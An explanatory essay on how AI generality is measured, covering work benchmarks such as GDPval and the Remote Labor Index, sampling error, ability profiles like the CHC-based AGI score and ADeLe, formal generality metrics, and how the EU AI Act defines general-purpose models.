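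Evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that on another test the best model matched or beat experts in 47.6% of comparisons. Both tests used real professional work done at a computer, and both measured whether the AI did at least as well as a person, yet one score was 19 times the other. The first test had longer projects and more visual work, which probably explains most of the gap. Both scores are out of date, but at the time, someone who had seen only one of them would have been badly mistaken about how much computer work AI could do.

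Mazeika and colleagues also reported the value of the projects an agent completed, out of a possible $143,991, and what they call "autoflation", the percentage by which the cheapest mix of people and AI would reduce the cost of all the projects. Autoflation is the total saving from task-based economics, calculated from tests instead of ratings, so it has the same advantage of not depending on how many projects someone splits the work into.

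*Agents' Last Exam* starts from O\*NET and the official occupational classification. Its organisers grouped occupations that use similar software into 55 fields, left out occupations whose main work isn't digital, and collected 1,490 test cases from professionals' past projects. Every field has at least one case, which is less impressive than it sounds because the organisers defined the fields themselves. By their count, 16 major earlier benchmarks together miss 13 of the fields.

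Some tests are designed to cover only a few occupations. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks, more than twice as many as the public part of GDPval, but they come from only three jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. It can measure fairly precisely how good a system is at those jobs, but a system with no other professional skill could still get a perfect score.

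Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP or from O\*NET is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few industries that can make good use of the best models, so they test 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and omit government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when they published the test in November 2026. Their argument is sensible for investors but doesn't work for measuring generality, because a system that became excellent at all 11 domains and useless at everything else would appear to have made enormous progress.

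### Long tasks and varied tasks

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something that people often mistake for generality. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a system succeeds half the time. METR gives a system many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results, in effect

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

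where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the system's horizon and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 1. The system then succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's tasks have come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon describes the length of tasks a system can complete in those fields. A system can have a long horizon and still do only one kind of task. For example, a typist needs about four hours to write out an hour of speech, so ten hours of recordings take a full working week. A good transcription tool therefore has a horizon of at least a week on transcription.

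AI tests also vary independently in length and range. These figures are from *Agents' Last Exam*, which sorted the tests using its own list of 55 fields.

| Test | What it contains | Time a task takes | Fields, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | Seconds | 26 |
| SWE-bench | Bug fixes in Python software | Minutes to hours | 5 |
| GDPval | Work products from top-earning occupations | Hours to days | 16 |
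| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Hours to days | 14 |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Professionals' past projects | Hours to weeks | 55 |

A rising horizon is still some evidence of generality, because long tasks tend to need several abilities. A week-long market study requires finding data, analysing them, writing well and noticing when a source is wrong. GDPval's first results suggest that task length matters outside programming too, since the models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But a horizon, like a count, can depend on how testers divide the work, such as whether they set a whole report or each chapter as a task.

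### How far off a sample can be

Suppose a system passes 80% of 220 tasks that testers drew at random from a long list. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{220}} \approx \pm 5.3 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Sampling removes most of the extra work of using a long list. If the 220 tasks were a random sample of all 18,838 O\*NET task statements, the tester could estimate that the system does about 15,000 of them, give or take 1,000, without testing the other 18,618.

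The calculation assumes that each task is independent of the others. GDPval has five public tasks for each occupation, and a system that writes one good legal brief will probably do well on the next legal task too. If results within an occupation have a correlation of $\rho$ and there are $m$ tasks per occupation, the sample is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the 220 tasks are worth about 122, and the margin grows to ±7.1 points. This is also the order-2 effective number of tasks, if we set the similarity of two tasks from the same occupation to 0.2 and of all others to zero. Duplicates add nothing to a count of variety, and for the same reason they add nothing to a sample.

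More tasks from the same occupations help less than one might expect. The margins in this table again assume that the system passes 80%.

| Sample | Tasks | Margin if independent | Margin if $\rho$ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 occupations, 5 tasks each | 220 | ±5.3 | ±7.1 |
| 44 occupations, 30 tasks each | 1,320 | ±2.2 | ±5.6 |
| 264 occupations, 5 tasks each | 1,320 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 |

OpenAI's full set of 1,320 tasks (second row) is six times the size of the public set, but it reduces the margin only from 7.1 to 5.6 points. If we want to generalise to other occupations, the margin would never fall below 5.3 points however many tasks we added from the same 44 occupations, so testers who care about range should add occupations before they add tasks.

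A sample that measures the overall pass rate fairly well can be too small to measure the rate for each occupation. If a system passes four of the five tasks for pharmacists, its true pass rate on pharmacists' work could be anything from about 28% to 99%. Even five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 48%. To measure an 80% pass rate to within 5 percentage points in every occupation, testers would need nearly 250 tasks for each, or about 11,000 for all 44. GDPval publishes scores for each occupation, but they can't give us a reliable count of the occupations a system can handle.

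Strictly, these margins don't apply to any of the tests above, because nobody drew their tasks at random. OpenAI chose occupations by wages, and its experts then chose which pieces of their own work to turn into tasks. They may have favoured interesting projects or ones with tidy files. A fairer method would be to draw task statements at random and pay people in the relevant occupations to write a realistic task for each, even the dull ones.

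### Work that the tests leave out

A margin of error does not account for work that had no chance of getting into the sample. GDPval excludes physical work, communication between people, proprietary software, personal data, and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues excluded local photography, because someone has to be there, and search engine optimisation, because the results take too long to appear. They also excluded projects that require the freelancer to deal with people.

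The possible error from these gaps is much larger than the sampling error. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 O\*NET tasks that involve using a computer, which is about 31% of the list. Even if we knew that a system would pass exactly 80% of them, it could do anywhere from 25% of the whole list, if it failed everything else, to 94%, if it passed everything else, so a larger sample from the 31% can't narrow that range.

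For physical work, the answer is usually easy. A language model without a robot can't do it, so a tester can enter a zero without running any tests. It's harder to know what to assume about the other kinds of excluded work:

- Interactive work. GDPval includes the supervisors of police and detectives, but only the part of their job that ends in a file. A system might write an excellent duty roster and be hopeless at calming an officer who has just come from a shooting. Wang and colleagues found that dealing with other people is part of most jobs and largely absent from tests of agents.
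- Confidential work. Professionals can't give testers a client's medical records or the terms of an unannounced merger. Secrecy doesn't make work harder in itself, but developers will also have had fewer examples to train on, so systems may well do worse on it.
- Poorly specified work. GDPval's requests explain what to do and where to find the information, and graders thought that 89% of them were as clear as real instructions. OpenAI tried cutting the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out things like where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. OpenAI also points out that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write.

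Testers prefer work that they can check, and this probably makes systems look more general than they are. *Agents' Last Exam* rejects the task of designing a role-playing game with monsters, because there is no objective way to mark it, but accepts the task of reproducing an existing game, which is very different from inventing one that people enjoy. Developers can also train a system more easily on work that a computer can mark, so AI is likely to learn easily tested work first. A pass rate from such tests is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well a system would do on the work they leave out.

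### Where to set the pass mark

GDPval compares AI work with an expert's, but employers often need only work that is good enough. OpenAI took a sample of cases in which graders had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was. The experts rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work. In the remaining 48% or so, they found GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the human's.

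GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If 71% of the other 61% was at least acceptable, another 43% of its work was usable, for a total of 82%. Lowering the pass mark from "as good as an expert" to "usable" therefore more than doubles the share of tasks that GPT-5 passes. If the same rates held for all 1,470 O\*NET tasks in GDPval's occupations, GPT-5's count would rise from about 570 to about 1,200. The EU's word "competently" sounds closer to usable, while "outperform humans" in OpenAI's Charter is stricter than GDPval's measure, since a tie wouldn't be enough.

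Scores also depend on which people the models are compared with. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write tasks, so its models had to match people who were probably much better than average. The same models would have won more often against typical workers. A model as good as the expert would also score above 50%, because ties count towards its score. For example, two equally good experts who tie 10% of the time would each win or tie in 55% of comparisons.

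GDPval's averaging across tasks is a more serious problem for measuring generality than how high it sets its standard. Suppose one system produces work as good as the expert's on every task and wins half of its comparisons by luck. Another wins every comparison in 22 occupations and loses every one in the other 22. Both have a win rate of 50%, but the first is far more general. Testers could avoid this by counting the tasks the system passes, where passing might mean winning or tying at least half of the nine comparisons for that task.

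Partial credit similarly obscures how many tasks a system can complete. In *Agents' Last Exam*, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% on the easiest group of tasks but fully passed only 38.1% of them. On the hardest group, it averaged 11.2% and passed none. It passed 24% of tasks overall. OpenAI's July 2026 table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 46.9% on the same benchmark, probably because it reports the average with partial credit. If so, the table's 52.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol is also an average and doesn't mean that the model completed half of the tasks.

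Testers also have to decide how many attempts a system gets. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of tests of AI at work, lists three pass rates for *APEX-Agents*: success on a single attempt, at least one success in eight, and success in all eight. A system with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once on almost every task, but all eight times on only about 6% of tasks. The at-least-once rate suits someone who will check the work and can pick the best version, while a hospital that wants to leave a system unsupervised needs something closer to the all-eight rate.

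Checking also costs time, which gives another way to set the mark. *GDPval* calculates how long a task takes if an expert asks the model first, reviews the result, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H.$$

Here $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the review time, $w$ is the model's win rate and $H$ is the time the expert needs alone. Experts took 404 minutes on average for the public tasks and 109 minutes to review a result, while GPT-5 took less than 5 minutes. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. To halve the time, which is the usual standard for calling a task exposed to AI, a model would need a win rate of about 78%. GPT-5.2's 70.9% would not have been enough, but GPT-5.5's 84.9% brings the total down to about 175 minutes, assuming that reviewing takes as long as before. By this standard, the average GDPval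 task became exposed between December 2025 and April 2026.

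## Measuring generality without a task list

Every method described so far starts from a list of tasks or a sample from such a list, so the result depends partly on who wrote the list and how finely they divided the work. For more than a century, psychologists have estimated people's underlying abilities from tests of memory, vocabulary or arithmetic, without listing the work people do. Several groups have tried to profile the abilities of AI systems in a similar way. Other researchers compare a system's success on easy and hard problems, average its performance over every task a computer could represent, or measure how efficiently it learns.

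### Scoring ten human abilities

Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Later psychologists thought *g* left out a good deal. In 1993, John Carroll published a reanalysis of several hundred sets of test results. Others combined his reanalysis with work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has *g* at the top, ten broad abilities such as short-term memory in the middle, and more than seventy narrow abilities at the bottom.

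Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned this theory into a score in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they make each of ten abilities worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
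| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's points are divided among its parts. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can check a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes the score harder to train for, but two graders can reach different totals. OpenAI has since replaced both models in the table.

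The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use differ slightly from the ten in CHC theory. The version of CHC that Burden and colleagues reproduce has one ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories and two for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues split the memory ability in two and merge the two kinds of speed. If we return to the theory's grouping, with ten points for each ability, and put five of the ten speed tests under each kind of speed, GPT-5 loses two points for memory and gains three for speed, so its total rises from 57 to 58.

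Other regroupings change the score more. GPT-5 scores 66% if we split each of its three best abilities into two, with the same result in both halves, and 49% if we split three of its worst instead. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one of many possible choices and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% with no ability to store new memories, and it would have to relearn the context of its work in every conversation. They recommend reporting the whole profile of abilities.

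Researchers also disagree about which human abilities are worth measuring in a machine. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, think that working memory and processing speed are not very informative about AI systems. These two abilities account for 20 of the 100 points above. Without them, GPT-5 would score 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

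A deeper worry is that factor analysis finds only the ways people differ. If every adult can do something about equally well, such as remembering this morning's conversation in the afternoon, it may never appear as a separate ability in human test results. AI systems might lack such an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem for memory storage by scoring it separately, and GPT-5's score of zero on it is probably the most informative number in the table.

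Anyone measuring generality without a task list also has to decide how to treat workarounds. A model that cannot store memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make systems look more general than they are. This seems right for long projects, since the record eventually becomes too long to reread. The objection to web search is weaker, because it is usually sensible for a well-educated adult to look something up.

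### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework written at Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of tools and would test the whole system, including any tools that come with it, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

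Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also has two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the eight.

Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system would probably cope in many settings if it scored above the human median on all ten faculties, but would probably struggle with some real work if it scored below the median on any one of them.

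Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about one in eleven. A system that just cleared the median on all ten would therefore have more even abilities than most people, though many of them would be far better than it at something.

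Burnell and colleagues don't combine the ten results into a total, so it matters little that the composite faculties overlap with the basic ones. But they give profiles only for hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are scarce for four of the ten faculties: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also regard these tests as a complement to trials on real work, which are better for predicting economic effects.

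### Success at different levels of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, need no list of abilities. They ask how a system's success changes as problems get harder. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of problems of difficulty $h$ that it solves. They define

$$\text{capability } \Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \text{spread } S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}.$$

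Capability is roughly how far up the difficulty scale a system gets. Spread is zero if the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, and grows the more the system fails easier problems while solving harder ones.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A system that solves half the problems at every level has a capability of 5. The integral inside the square root is $0.5 \times 50 = 25$, so the spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$. The table compares this system with two others of the same capability. The last column gives generality rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

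| Problems the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| None up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

A system that fails half of even the easiest problems probably can't solve some kinds of problem at all. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of a system that always fails one of four types. Its mixed results on easy problems reveal this gap even if testers have never sorted the problems by type. The calculation also works for a single system, whereas principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions behind benchmark scores, needs many different systems.

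Researchers tried the measure on people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series and missed easy ones that followed another pattern. In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between capability and rescaled generality was only 0.03, so the two can vary almost independently.

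This sense of generality differs from the ordinary one, because a system that solves only the most trivial problems of every kind has infinite generality but almost no capability. We need to measure both to know the range of useful things a system can do.

The measure also depends on how tasks are split. Suppose half the problems at every level are translation and half are arithmetic, and a system can only translate. It solves half the problems at every level, so its generality is 0.20. If someone splits each translation problem into five, the system solves 83% at every level. Its capability rises from 5 to 8.3 and its generality from 0.20 to 0.27, though it can still only translate.

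Someone also has to decide how difficult each problem is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers from measurements of their petals and sepals. The most general program was a kind of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine, which works quite differently, under another. Choosing a measure would be harder still across occupations, since it isn't obvious whether drafting a lease is harder than diagnosing a faulty pump. Language models that solve university mathematics but make mistakes in basic arithmetic look odd if we use human difficulty, but their results might look regular on a scale based on what is hard for machines.

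### Averaging over every possible task

Another way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote DeepMind's framework, and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In 2007 they gave this idea a formula, which they called universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi.$$

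Here $\pi$ is the system, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. Each environment gives the system observations and rewards in response to its actions. Chess against a fixed opponent is one example. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the system's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that needs 20 bits therefore gets 1/1,024 of the weight of one that needs 10.

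Nobody can calculate the result. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the more basic obstacle is that $K$ cannot be computed. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Joel Veness later approximated the formula by testing systems on randomly chosen short programs.

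The formula meets two of the conditions for a principled count. No developer can choose the list, because it contains every environment, and identical environments count as one. But the weights depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would get a very large weight. Switching languages changes $K$ by at most a constant, but $K$ is in the exponent, so the weights can change by a huge factor. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can reverse judgements about which systems are intelligent. Even with a sensible language, the simplest environments dominate the sum, so a system can score high without doing well in a wide range of environments.

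Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They point out that language models' scores on puzzle tests of intelligence often don't match users' preferences or performance on practical tasks such as answering questions. They keep the assumption that a system should do many tasks, but drop two others that often come with it: that a fixed set of tasks can represent the system's ability, and that a real property called intelligence explains its success.

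In one thought experiment, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who trains only for handball and badminton gets a robot that fails at polo. An engineer who looks for a general "athletic intelligence" also fails, because no single representation can serve all three games. The example assumes this last point without proving it, and people who are good at one sport tend to pick up others faster.

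Dhar and colleagues' basic definition of generality is a system's expected performance on a task drawn at random from some distribution. If every O\*NET task statement is equally likely to be drawn, and performance is either pass or fail, this is the share of those tasks that the system passes. The researchers accept that testers must specify a diverse and representative sample, so their definition leaves open what to sample from and how to tell tasks apart.

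They recognise that an average can hide important differences, so they add a measure of spread that they attribute to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But the formula they print differs from the 2021 original and can rate a better system as less general. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 gets a generality of 0.31, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets 0.11. A system that solves only the problems between difficulty 5 and 10 also gets 0.31. Their case for generality doesn't depend on this formula, but testers should use the 2021 version.

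### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill. With enough training data or enough hand-written rules, a program can become excellent at chess without being any better at learning a new game. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, for each task,

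$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{how far the system must generalise}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}},$$

and a system's intelligence is the average over some range of tasks. If two programs reach the same standard at a card game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, a count of tasks treats them alike. Chollet's measure gives the faster learner a much higher score, provided that both started with the same knowledge.

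Chollet also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas, such as counting and recognising objects, and each has its own rule, so memorising earlier solutions should not help much. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC in December 2024. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025) relies on a similar distinction between skills and the ability that generates them.

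The ability to learn new tasks is a good test of generality, because a bundle of narrow programs doesn't have it. Burnell and colleagues note that the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* already included learning to solve unfamiliar problems in its description of general systems.

But Chollet's average still needs a range of tasks, so someone must still choose them and decide what counts as a separate task. The denominator is also hard to measure for a language model, which has read a large part of the internet. Nobody can easily say how much of that reading counts as experience of a particular puzzle. And if a system can do ten thousand tasks, an employer or regulator who wants to know what it can do now has little reason to rate it lower for having learned them slowly and at enormous expense.

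Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call these the *potential* and *actual* views of general intelligence, and they think their measure could suit both. Ability batteries are a compromise between the two views because they include learning as one ability among several. Learning is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, and storing new memories counts for 10 of the 100 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery.

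### The European framework

Burden and colleagues wanted a method that regulators could apply to real models under the EU AI Act. They began with 14 abilities that Tolan and co-authors had adapted from CHC and other sources in 2021, including planning, navigation and emotional self-control. They kept the four they considered most relevant:

- attention and search, which means picking out relevant information;
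- comprehension and expression, in language or another medium;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They made the tasks very broad, so that a "wide range", in the terms of their footnote, could be as few as three or four tasks. They first exclude any model that can't follow flexible instructions, whether given in text, in speech or through examples. They judge a model that works in several media on its best one.

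To measure the four domains, they use ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou and colleagues developed. Before ADeLe rates any models, a language model reads each question and uses written rubrics to score how much the question demands of each ability, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. For example, a child's puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on 18 scales: 11 for thinking abilities, five for areas of knowledge, and two for other sources of difficulty.

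One of those two scales, volume, helps with the problem of merging tasks. If an exam question contains ten simple additions and requires all ten answers to be right, small errors accumulate, and a plain score would make the system look poor at arithmetic. ADeLe instead rates the question as high in volume, with the same low demand for quantitative reasoning as a single addition. The other scale, atypicality, measures how unusual a question is, since models may have memorised common ones.

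Once the questions have ratings, a tester runs a model on them. The model's ability in a domain is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, a convention that METR also uses for its time horizon. When measuring one domain, the tester drops questions that demand more of any other domain. For example, a question that needs level 2 attention and level 5 reasoning is not used to measure attention, because a model could fail it through weak reasoning.

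Burden and colleagues then averaged each model's abilities. The table shows whether each of the 15 models would count as general-purpose at three possible thresholds. The "R1-distilled" models are small models by the Chinese company Alibaba that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. A number followed by B is a model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Average ability | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
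|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | Yes | No | No |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 2.85 | No | No | No |
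| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.63 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.35 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | No | No | No |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | No | No | No |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | No | No | No |

Moving the threshold from 3.5 to 4.5 cuts the number of general-purpose models from eight to one. Burden and colleagues leave the choice to regulators, but they say that 4.0 seems to match people's intuitive idea of a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o. In their table, however, GPT-4o scores just below 4.0, while a model with only 14 billion parameters passes. Any threshold from 2.9 to 3.6 would give the same eight models, so a regulator who wanted a stable answer might choose one in that range, though the range could disappear with a different selection of models.

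The meaning of the levels is also unsettled. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale against people, so that one person in a thousand could answer a level 3 question and one in ten thousand a level 4 question. Checking this directly would be impractical at the highest levels, where testers might need a hundred thousand people to find one who succeeds, so Burden and colleagues propose extrapolating from easier questions. They describe a threshold of 3.0 as intermediate, but if the calibration worked as planned, even that would be far stricter than the Act's word "competently" suggests.

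The method of averaging the domain scores made little difference. For most of the 15 models, the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean were within 0.1 of each other. But all 15 are language models with fairly even abilities, and the choice of average matters most for systems with uneven abilities, because the geometric and harmonic means give more influence to low scores. A hypothetical specialist with a 5 in three domains and a 1 in the fourth would get 4.0 with the ordinary average, 3.3 with the geometric mean and 2.5 with the harmonic mean. The European Commission eventually adopted a different rule, based mainly on the computing power used in training.

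### Do domains bring the counting problem back?

Measures of generality that don't use a task list still depend on how many domains, abilities or scales they include. Burden and colleagues use four domains, Hendrycks and colleagues ten abilities, Burnell and colleagues a different set of ten faculties, and Zhou and colleagues 18 scales. None of these is obviously the right number, and the choice can determine which systems qualify as general.

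Burden and colleagues' experiment covers four domains: language, reasoning, attention and learning. Language is split into comprehension and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative. When they tested rules that require a model to pass in a minimum number of domains, they counted these parts separately, which gave six abilities. A model that does well in language and reasoning but badly in attention and learning would pass four of the six abilities but only two of the four domains. If the rule is that a model must pass more than half, the model is general-purpose by the first count but not by the second.

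The best reply is that we can check a list of abilities in a way that we can't check a list of tasks. If the scales describe something real, a model's profile should predict its success on questions it has never seen. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We can expect the system to fail because it falls short on the second ability. In practice, they train a statistical model to predict success from the ratings. Burden and colleagues report that when an AI model gets one question right and another wrong, the predictor's accuracy in picking out the one it got right is usually at least 85%.

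The predictions were also more accurate than those of programs that compare the wording of questions, especially on new kinds of tasks and new benchmarks. This suggests a rule for how many abilities to count. Splitting "reasoning" into two scales is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions for new questions. O\*NET's analysts have no comparable test for whether advising and recommending should be one entry or two.

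According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the developers fixed the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores with factor analysis, on the premise that all cognitive tasks share some common ground. Because the scales are fixed, adding another system to the study, such as a chess engine, doesn't change a model's profile.

The reply has limits. The predictions come from all the scales together, plus a measure of how easy a question is to guess, so they support Zhou and colleagues' full profile better than Burden and colleagues' decision to keep four domains. They also concern benchmark questions with gradable answers, and a profile that predicts success on these could be worse at predicting success on a five-hour consulting report or a conversation with an upset client. Finally, predicting success on each question doesn't require a total score. Turning a profile into a single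 verdict still requires choosing weights or a minimum number of passes, and good predictions don't settle that choice.

Ability profiles could also improve the task counts they were meant to replace. Tolan and co-authors originally applied their 14 abilities to tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases as well as AI benchmarks. If researchers rated realistic versions of O\*NET's tasks with ADeLe's rubrics, they could treat two tasks as similar when both make the same demands. Advising on economic policy and recommending a policy would probably get almost identical ratings, and welding a pipe would get very different ones. Researchers could use those similarities in the formula for the effective number of tasks, and would have some evidence that a system able to do one of two similar tasks can do the other. The five knowledge scales are too broad to separate every specialism, so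 some tasks that need different experts would still get similar ratings. Researchers would also have to write the realistic versions first.

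## Turning a measure into a legal threshold

Researchers can publish a profile of a system's abilities without deciding whether the system is general, but regulators applying the EU AI Act need a yes-or-no answer, because a provider's duties depend on whether its model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models must document how they built the model, tell companies that build on it about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of open-source models can skip some of the paperwork, and providers of the most advanced models have extra duties, but the Act has no reduced set of duties for models that are only fairly general.

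If the threshold is too low, a start-up with a transcription tool has to write documents that nobody needs. If it is too high, a company that builds a medical assistant on somebody else's model may never learn what that model does badly.

### The wording of Article 3(63)

The 2026 amendments did not change the definition in Article 3(63), according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under that definition, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality", be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and be something developers can build into a variety of other products.

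"Significant generality" is the vaguest of these phrases. If generality means the range of tasks a model does competently, the phrase repeats the rest of the definition. Lawyers usually assume that each phrase in a law adds something, and this one could require a model to handle tasks it wasn't trained for. So far, the Commission's officials have instead treated it and the phrase about the range of tasks as a single requirement.

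The phrase "capable of" makes the model's abilities matter more than its advertised use. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a company that licenses a large language model only for answering customer emails is probably still providing a general-purpose model.

The Act sets no numerical pass mark for "competently" and does not indicate which one lawmakers had in mind. GPT-5's results on GDPval showed how much the choice of pass mark can change a count of tasks. The Act also gives no number for "wide range."

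Applying the word "distinct" requires a rule for telling tasks apart. Lawmakers did not use the word consistently, and recitals 98 and 99 refer instead to "distinctive tasks", which in ordinary English means tasks with a character of their own. This is probably a slip, since the Commission paraphrases recital 99 with "distinct".

Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. Under recital 97, the definition of a general-purpose model should rest on what the model can do. Under recital 98, however, models "should be considered" general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word, so people don't have to label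 anything. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model.

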